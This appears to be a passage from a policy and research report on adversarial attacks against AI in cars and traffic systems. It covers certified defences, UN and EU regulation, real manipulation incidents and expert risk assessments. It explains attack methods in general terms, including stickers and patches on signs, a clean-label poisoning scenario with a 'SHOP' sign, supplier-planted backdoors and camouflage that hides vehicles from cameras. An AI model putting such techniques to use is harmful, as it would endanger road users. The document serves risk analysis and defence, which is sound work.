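A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every change within stated limits, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet, which tests against known attacks can miss.

PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) protects an image classifier against a single patch by covering parts of the image. Its masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one must hide the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. The classifier labels the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, the method accepts that label, because at least one of them was produced with the patch fully hidden.

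If the answers differ, the method takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every possible second mask in turn. Suppose an attacker's patch turns "stop" into "speed limit", and one mask leaves the patch visible and gives the minority answer "speed limit". A second mask that hides the patch changes the answer to "stop", so the method rejects "speed limit". If a minority answer of "stop" comes from a mask that already hides the patch, it stays the same under every second mask, and the method accepts it. If every minority answer changes under some second mask, the method uses the majority answer.

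This works only if the model can recognise the sign with any two parts covered. The developer can check that for each clean photograph, and every photograph that passes is guaranteed to be classified correctly even if an attacker adds a patch. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, PatchCleanser classified 83.9 per cent of clean images correctly and could guarantee the right answer for 62.1 per cent against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. It therefore classified roughly a fifth of the images correctly but without a guarantee.

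Such a guarantee is narrow for use on roads. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills the picture, 2 per cent of the picture is a square about 11 centimetres on each side. The guarantee doesn't cover a larger sticker, or two stickers in different places. The method is also slow. With 36 masks, it has to run the model 36 times even on an unaltered picture, and a car has to process many pictures a second. The proof applies only to the classification of a single picture, not to the detector that finds the sign or to the car's braking.

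### What UN rules require of carmakers

The main international rule on vehicle cyber security is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The EU applies it to all new cars. Most of its requirements concern how the maker manages risk. The maker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cyber security management system. For each type of vehicle, the maker must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, manage the risks from its suppliers, and do "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures before approval. It must also report to the approval authority at least once a year on new attacks and whether its measures still work.

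The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, concentrating on risks that the maker's own assessment rated as high. If the maker rates altered road signs as a low risk, the authority is less likely to test for them.

An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. Several match attacks described earlier: one device posing as many vehicles, malicious messages on a car's internal network, interference with sensors, and parts that a supplier has engineered to enable an attack. The last might include a backdoored model, though the entry refers only to hardware and software in general. The regulation covers stickers on road signs less clearly, because it defines cyber security as protection from threats "to electrical or electronic components", and someone who puts tape on a speed-limit sign does not touch any part of a car. A cautious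 maker would still cover this risk, because the assessment must include any other relevant risk, but another maker could argue that it lies outside the regulation.

Two industry standards add some engineering detail. ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, sets out how to analyse threats and manage cyber security over a vehicle's life, without prescribing particular technical solutions. A footnote in Regulation 155 mentions it as an example of what an authority's staff should know. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, mainly errors that arise without an attacker. Makers don't have to follow either standard to get approval under Regulation 155, but they can use them as evidence of good practice.

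The first global rules for fully automated driving were adopted in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel text for countries that use a different system of vehicle rules, including the United States and China. Officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027 (AFP in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The rules do not cover driver assistance, so they would not have applied to any of the production cars in the previous section.

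According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new rules rely less on strict test methods with pass marks than on the maker's safety management, monitoring after release and a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), in which the US road-safety agency put the draft out for comment, shows that the draft also covers the maker's own test system and environment. AFP reports that tests must meet strict credibility criteria. These criteria should help when a simulator represents the world badly, but they would expose an insider who had quietly removed awkward scenarios only if the auditors looked closely enough.

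Officials are still working on guidance about which attacks makers must report. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would replace the example of a compromised safety-relevant control unit with any cyber security threat to such a unit. This would include threats that have not yet succeeded. But the wording still refers to the car's electronics, so it may be unclear whether makers must report a doctored road sign.

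### Cars and traffic systems under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples.

Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved cars. Vehicles are listed in Section B of the AI Act's first annex, and Article 2 exempts products in that section from most of the Act's duties. The Act instead amended the EU's vehicle regulations to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Carmakers will therefore have to meet requirements like those in Article 15 only once the Commission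 has written them into vehicle rules.

Under Annex III of the EU AI Act, AI in a city's traffic system is high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. The provider of such a component must meet Article 15 directly, rather than through vehicle rules.

However, a signal controller may not count as a safety component. The Act's introduction describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, narrowed the definition. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), by ERTICO, a partnership of European transport organisations, the definition now excludes systems used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance. A learned controller that only shortens queues seems to be performance optimisation,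 and separate equipment handles the safety task of preventing conflicting green lights. If regulators read the law this way, Article 15 would not cover controllers like the one in the Cologne simulation. A model that forecasts passenger numbers for a new bus lane would be even less likely to meet the definition.

The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties for systems in the third annex from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Public authorities have until August 2030 for their existing systems, which matters because cities own most traffic signals.

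The duties for AI in products under the first annex now start on 2 August 2028. ERTICO gives vehicle safety components as an example, but this is probably a mistake for type-approved cars, because these duties don't apply to them directly. The Omnibus amended the EU's aviation and machinery regulations alongside the AI Act, but not the vehicle regulations.

### Whether approval requires an adaptive attacker

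Neither the testing provisions of Regulation 155 nor Article 15 requires anyone to test a system against an attacker who knows its defences. The summaries of Regulation 185 by NHTSA and the UN forum do not mention such a test either. A maker can include one in its safety case or risk assessment, but it can also rely on standard attacks and report a defence that looks much stronger than it is.

Regulators might hesitate to require adaptive tests, and with good reason. Approval tests usually follow a fixed procedure, so that two laboratories get the same result and a maker can't complain of unfair treatment. An adaptive test can't be fixed in advance, because the attacker designs it after seeing the finished defence. Two capable teams might reach different results on the same car, and a failure to break the defence might reflect only the team's fatigue or lack of money. However, makers could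 easily tune their systems to a fixed list of adversarial patches, and the list would be out of date within a few years.

An authority could set the conditions of an attack test without specifying the attack. For example, it could give an independent team full access to the final software and a month to make the car miss a stop sign, then require the maker to publish the team's best result. This would not expose the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, but it would have revealed the flaws in many of the defences that failed in 2018 and 2020. Regulation 155 may already allow such a test. It requires an authority to refuse approval if the maker's testing was not appropriate and sufficient, and the authority could decide that a defence against altered signs needs testing by someone who knows how it works.

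## Real-world manipulation and expert estimates of the risk

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart through Berlin with 99 phones running Google Maps. The app showed nearly empty streets as congested because it counted 99 slow phones as 99 slow vehicles. A traffic program written entirely by hand could have made the same mistake. Weckert exploited the data, as in the Waze experiments described earlier, without breaking into any software or falsifying the phones' positions. Google replied that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but could not yet identify handcarts.

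On 1 September 2022, false orders sent dozens of taxis from the Russian company Yandex to the same stretch of Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road in Moscow, causing a traffic jam. People using the name of the hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility. Press reports called it a hack, but it is unclear whether the attackers broke into Yandex's software or just placed a large number of orders. Either way, the attack relied on false orders rather than a weakness in a learned model, and it would also have worked on a human dispatcher who believed the orders.

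In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the expansion of two robotaxi companies, Waymo and Cruise, disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A car with a cone on it stopped and usually stayed there until someone removed the cone. Waymo called this vandalism. It was an evasion attack only in the loose sense that the cone changed what the car's sensors recorded. The car had not necessarily misread anything, because there was an object on its bonnet and stopping was the cautious response. The activists exploited that caution, which may well have come from a hand-written rule.

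The clearest and most recent attack on a learned model took place in August 2026, when the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern past a roadside camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car*, the camera came from Flock, whose system reads licence plates and also identifies vehicles by make, colour, damage and roof racks. The camera recorded the Toyota but apparently did not classify it as a car. Swearingen said he had run about 31 million tests before wrapping the car.

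The evidence for this public demonstration is thin. It consists of one test reported by the person who developed the pattern, and a video about the car had not yet been released. The camera still recorded the car, so a person searching the footage could have found it. Nobody reported testing whether the pattern hides the Toyota from other cars. If it does, a driver who uses it for privacy from roadside cameras may also make a collision more likely.

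### Why an attack could go unrecorded

None of these people seems to have wanted to cause a crash. The NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), dated 30 January, states that nobody had recorded an attack aimed directly at a vehicle's onboard AI. The group is made up of representatives from EU member states, the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The assessment does cite recorded incidents in which attackers got into vehicles by other routes, and it warns that an attack on the AI would be hard to prove or to trace to anyone because the systems are so complex.

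An evasion attack is especially hard to find afterwards because it leaves the software unchanged. An engineer who inspects the car after a crash will find the approved model working as it did at release. The sticker may have washed off, or the attacker may have removed it. If the car stored only the model's output and not the camera image, the record will show only that the model detected no stop sign, as it would after an ordinary error. If the car was using driver assistance, investigators may reasonably conclude that the driver should have braked, and not look for another cause.

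US rules require companies to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving. But investigators cannot tell from the reported location, speed, weather and injuries whether a car missed an altered sign or a normal sign in low sun. To confirm an attack, they would need the altered object, the camera images and the exact version of the software. They could then test whether the car made the error only when the object was present. Even a positive result would not prove intent, since a torn poster or a badly repaired road can also cause a model to make errors.

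The value of a record with no known attacks therefore depends on how often investigators would recognise one. If ten attacks had caused crashes and investigators had a 5 per cent chance of recognising each, there would be a 60 per cent chance that they had recognised none. With a 50 per cent chance of recognising each, that would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Nobody has measured the real recognition rate. An attack on planning data would be even harder to notice because it would not cause a crash.

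A separate record from the roadside might help. *Researchers urge 'digital guardrails' to protect automated vehicles from cyberattacks*, from CCAT, a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, describes work by three American universities on detecting odd vehicle behaviour with roadside sensors. This method does not depend on data from the vehicle, which an attacker may have compromised. The sensors could record that a car swerved on a clear road, but not why. That record might help investigators work out where to look while the sticker was still there.

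### European assessments of 2021 and 2026

Without a record of attacks to count, anyone who wants to estimate the risk has to use scenarios, experiments or expert opinion.

In a 2021 report for ENISA and the Commission's research centre, Dede and colleagues described five hypothetical attacks. They wrote that all the evidence at the time came from theory and from experiments in laboratories and controlled environments. They rated each attack's impact, how easy it would be to detect, and how far its effects might spread, but not how likely it was. The table shows four of the attacks, and the other involves jamming or faking the wireless signals that a car relies on.

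| Scenario | How the attacker gets in | Impact | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs or lane markings | Stickers, paint or projected light | Medium to high | Low |
| False inputs to the planning software | A break-in over the internet, or access during maintenance | High | High |
| Poisoned training data for stop signs | A fake sign that cars report to the maker | High | Medium |
| A malicious software update | A break-in at the maker's servers, or an employee | High to crucial | High |

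Both scenarios with a high rating for spread depend on ordinary security failures. In the second scenario, the attacker exploits a flaw in the car's entertainment and navigation unit, moves to the internal network, and makes small changes to the data that a reinforcement-learning model receives. In the fourth scenario, the attacker sends the whole fleet a new image-recognition model that cannot detect pedestrians. These attacks could do enormous damage, but an attacker who can install any software on a fleet has no particular need to corrupt a learned model.

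In the poisoning scenario, the attacker corrupts the training data without breaking into the maker's systems. The attacker puts up a sign that looks like a stop sign but reads "SHOP". Passing cars stop and report the sign to the maker as an unusual case. An employee correctly decides that the picture does not show a stop sign and labels it "do not stop". The attacker repeats this with several cars so that the example is more likely to influence the next version of the model. To make cars ignore a real stop sign after the update, the attacker needs only a sticker that turns the T into an H.

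This resembles a clean-label attack, since the employee's label is correct. Dede and colleagues note that a careful check of reported anomalies could easily catch it. However, if the false examples got through that check, the fault would be hard to find in the finished model, and every updated car would have it.

The NIS Cooperation Group added estimates of likelihood in 2026. National experts identified 107 risks to connected and automated vehicles and rated the impact and likelihood of each. Delegates discussed the results at a workshop and in follow-up talks. They counted 14 as top risks, using a threshold of critical impact and medium likelihood. The experts rated none of the 107 as both critical and highly likely.

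Two of the top risks are attacks on learned models. In one, an attacker uses adversarial techniques to change how an automated driving or driver-assistance system behaves. In the other, a hostile country tampers with the system during training so that it misbehaves in particular situations abroad, perhaps on command. This would be a backdoor planted by a supplier. A third top risk is a conventional break-in, in which an attacker reaches the driving software through another part of the car.

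The group supports its rating of adversarial techniques with published demonstrations: stickers on signs, the split-second images that stopped a Tesla, and a 2025 attack in which researchers deceived a LiDAR sensor from 110 metres away while the target vehicle was travelling at 60 km/h. These results show that such attacks can work, and the experts judged them plausible on a road. The results are much weaker evidence of how many people would attempt an attack, which also affects the likelihood.

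The assessment's purpose may have influenced its emphasis. It accompanies the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), and one of its main recommendations is to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, including suppliers of decision-making systems. Governments have good reason to consider what a hostile state could do through a supplier, even if it has never done so, but a list of such risks doesn't predict which attacks will happen.

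### RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied a military problem in which one side uses AI to find a valuable vehicle from the air and the other tries to hide it. They concluded that attacks of this kind pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

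In their first experiment, however, secrecy gave the defender little protection against attacks on digital images. They trained a small image classifier to 73 per cent accuracy, then attacked it with gradient sign steps. An attacker with full access reduced its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker without the training data or the model's design, who built a surrogate from other data, still reduced it to 18 per cent.

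The attack was much harder to carry out with a real vehicle. The researchers attached printed patches to a Jeep Wrangler, placed others on the ground along its route, and filmed the vehicle from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres). They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors they used. The patches had cut detection almost to zero in digital tests, but in the real footage they interfered with the detectors at some heights and stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. A weakness of the test is that two of the detectors were not designed for desert scenes and none had a category for Jeeps.

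Surveillance aircraft fly far higher than the drone did. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at such distances, which rules it out for anything that moves. They also calculated what would happen if a patch somehow worked on 99 per cent of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. (Here too, real failures would probably come in clusters.)

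The RAND team also simulated hiding vehicles from radar with small metal reflectors. The reflectors lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining it on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56. The reflectors would also appear as bright spots that draw an analyst's attention. Someone with a suitable radio transmitter could add false information to the radar image that would deceive people as well as the AI. The team saw no sense in an attack that could fool only the AI when a similar effort might fool both.

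Much of this does not carry over to roads. A car's camera passes within a few metres of a sign, at a height and angle that an attacker can predict, so even a small pattern can appear large enough to work. In the RAND scenario, analysts review every detection, while a car may have to brake within a second. Most importantly, the RAND team studied only attempts to hide something and left decoys for later work, so its results provide no reassurance about false signs. In the tests on production cars, creating a false sign was much easier than hiding a real one, and the RAND results are consistent with that difference.

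The wrapped Toyota was also an attempt to hide a vehicle, but from a fixed roadside camera that saw the car close up. Such a camera is far easier to fool than one on a distant aircraft. If the reported result holds up, the RAND conclusion applies only to the conditions in which the team tested it.

### Reviews of the research and a first ranking

Experts have few experiments to draw on that show how an error affects the vehicle's behaviour. In *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving systems. They counted 63 entries, because some papers covered more than one part of the system. Only 16 entries (25.4 per cent) included a test of the whole driving system, in simulation or with a real vehicle. For camera-based object detection, the most popular subject, the share was 7.4 per cent. By comparison,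 every study of attacks on drones that they considered had tested the whole system.

The share in the wider literature is probably lower still, because Shen and colleagues excluded papers that altered digital images without explaining how an attacker could do the same on a road. Two-thirds of the attacks they included assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the target, and fewer than one in ten worked without any access to its internals. None targeted the software that predicts other vehicles' movements or plans the car's path.

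They also tested stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector alone often contradicted those for the complete simulated system, so attacks that worked better on the detector were not reliably more dangerous. The review covers work up to about the start of 2022. Later studies, including the tests on production cars, have filled part of the gap.

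Grosse and Alahi (2024) took a broader approach in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, reviewing more than 170 papers, including work on backdoors, privacy and model theft. They introduced qualitative measures of how exposed a system is to an attack and how severe the result would be. They called for more realistic evaluations and more studies of whole systems, as Shen's review had almost three years earlier. They also found too little research on attacks during training and on whether attacks transfer between models.

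Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to put numbers on the likelihood that someone would use each type of attack. They found eight types in 56 papers and listed seven factors that might influence an attacker's choice. Their first ranking uses three of these: how easy the attack is to deploy, how well the attacker can conceal it, and how little it costs. Each factor gets a value of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, and the score is the product:

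score = ease of deployment × concealment × low cost

| Attack | Ease | Concealment | Low cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a road object, such as a person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Computed patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
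| Projected light, lasers or sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

A laser attack can succeed very often in experiments, but the equipment costs around $10,000, is awkward to carry and is visible to everyone on the street. A poster of a pedestrian needs only a printer and looks like an advertisement.

A score of 1 means only that an attack got the best value on every factor, so the scores should not be read as probabilities. Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that the values are subjective, and small changes to them can alter the ranking. If cheaper 3D printing raised the cost value for shaped objects from 1/3 to 2/3, their score would double to 0.67 and they would tie with patches for second place. The ranking also leaves out how well an attack works and how much harm it does, so a poster that never fooled a car could still rank first. Chakraborty and Chen plan to add the other four factors and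 to replace their judgements with data, including results from a user study.

### Why the assessments disagree

The table compares what each assessment set out to estimate.

| Assessment | Date | Method | Attacks considered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dede and colleagues | 2021 | Hypothetical scenarios | Outsiders and insiders attacking automated cars | Harm and spread |
| Shen and colleagues | 2022 | Review of 53 papers | Published attacks on driving systems | Quality of the evidence |
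| Zhang and colleagues (RAND) | December 2022 | Experiments and a military scenario | Hiding a vehicle from aerial sensors | Feasibility |
| Chakraborty and Chen | April 2024 | Subjective scores | Physical attacks on a car's perception | Likelihood of use |
| Grosse and Alahi | December 2024 | Review of over 170 papers | Attacks on AI throughout the car | Exposure and severity |
| NIS Cooperation Group | January 2026 | Ratings by national experts | Malicious acts, including by hostile states | Impact and likelihood |

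The assessments are not fully independent, because Chen also helped to write Shen's review and led much of the work on production cars. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies by unconnected researchers.

Separating harm from likelihood resolves some of the disagreement. Chakraborty and Chen ranked posters and patches highest because almost anyone could use them. Dede and colleagues gave altered signs a low rating for spread because each sign affects only the cars that pass it. Both ratings can be right because the easiest attacks reach few vehicles, while those that could reach a whole fleet require a break-in, a dishonest supplier or a way into the training data.

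Experts disagree about projected images. Chakraborty and Chen rank them joint last because passers-by would notice a projector, while the NIS Cooperation Group cites them as evidence for one of its top risks. Someone who sets up a projector beside a road is conspicuous, but someone who hacks into a digital billboard need not be there. The billboard attack would be much easier to conceal than Chakraborty and Chen assume, though it would first require conventional hacking. The 2025 LiDAR attack raises a similar doubt about the low rank of lasers, because an attacker 110 metres away is harder to spot, although the distance doesn't make the equipment any cheaper.

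RAND and the NIS Cooperation Group both considered attacks by hostile states, but they assumed different levels of access. RAND assumed the attacker has to fool a finished system from outside, while the group considered a state that can influence a supplier and change the system before the car reaches its owner. A state with that much influence might find it simpler to hide a conventional command in a software update, which the group also counts as a top risk, than to attack the model. A backdoor in the model would be worth the extra effort mainly if investigators were less likely to find it.

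The same comparison applies to vandals. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can steal the sign, which works on human drivers too and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who wants to block a street can order taxis to it. The attackers in Berlin, Moscow and San Francisco all chose simple methods like these, which is consistent with RAND's conclusion.

Attacking the model makes more sense when people must not notice anything wrong, or when the attacker wants to affect only one make of car. The journalist Benn Jordan recently demonstrated the first case, which Carscoops mentions alongside the wrapped Toyota, by putting a clear sticker on a licence plate. The sticker left the characters readable to people but scrambled them for the software. Covering the plate would defeat the camera more reliably, but any police officer behind the car would see it.
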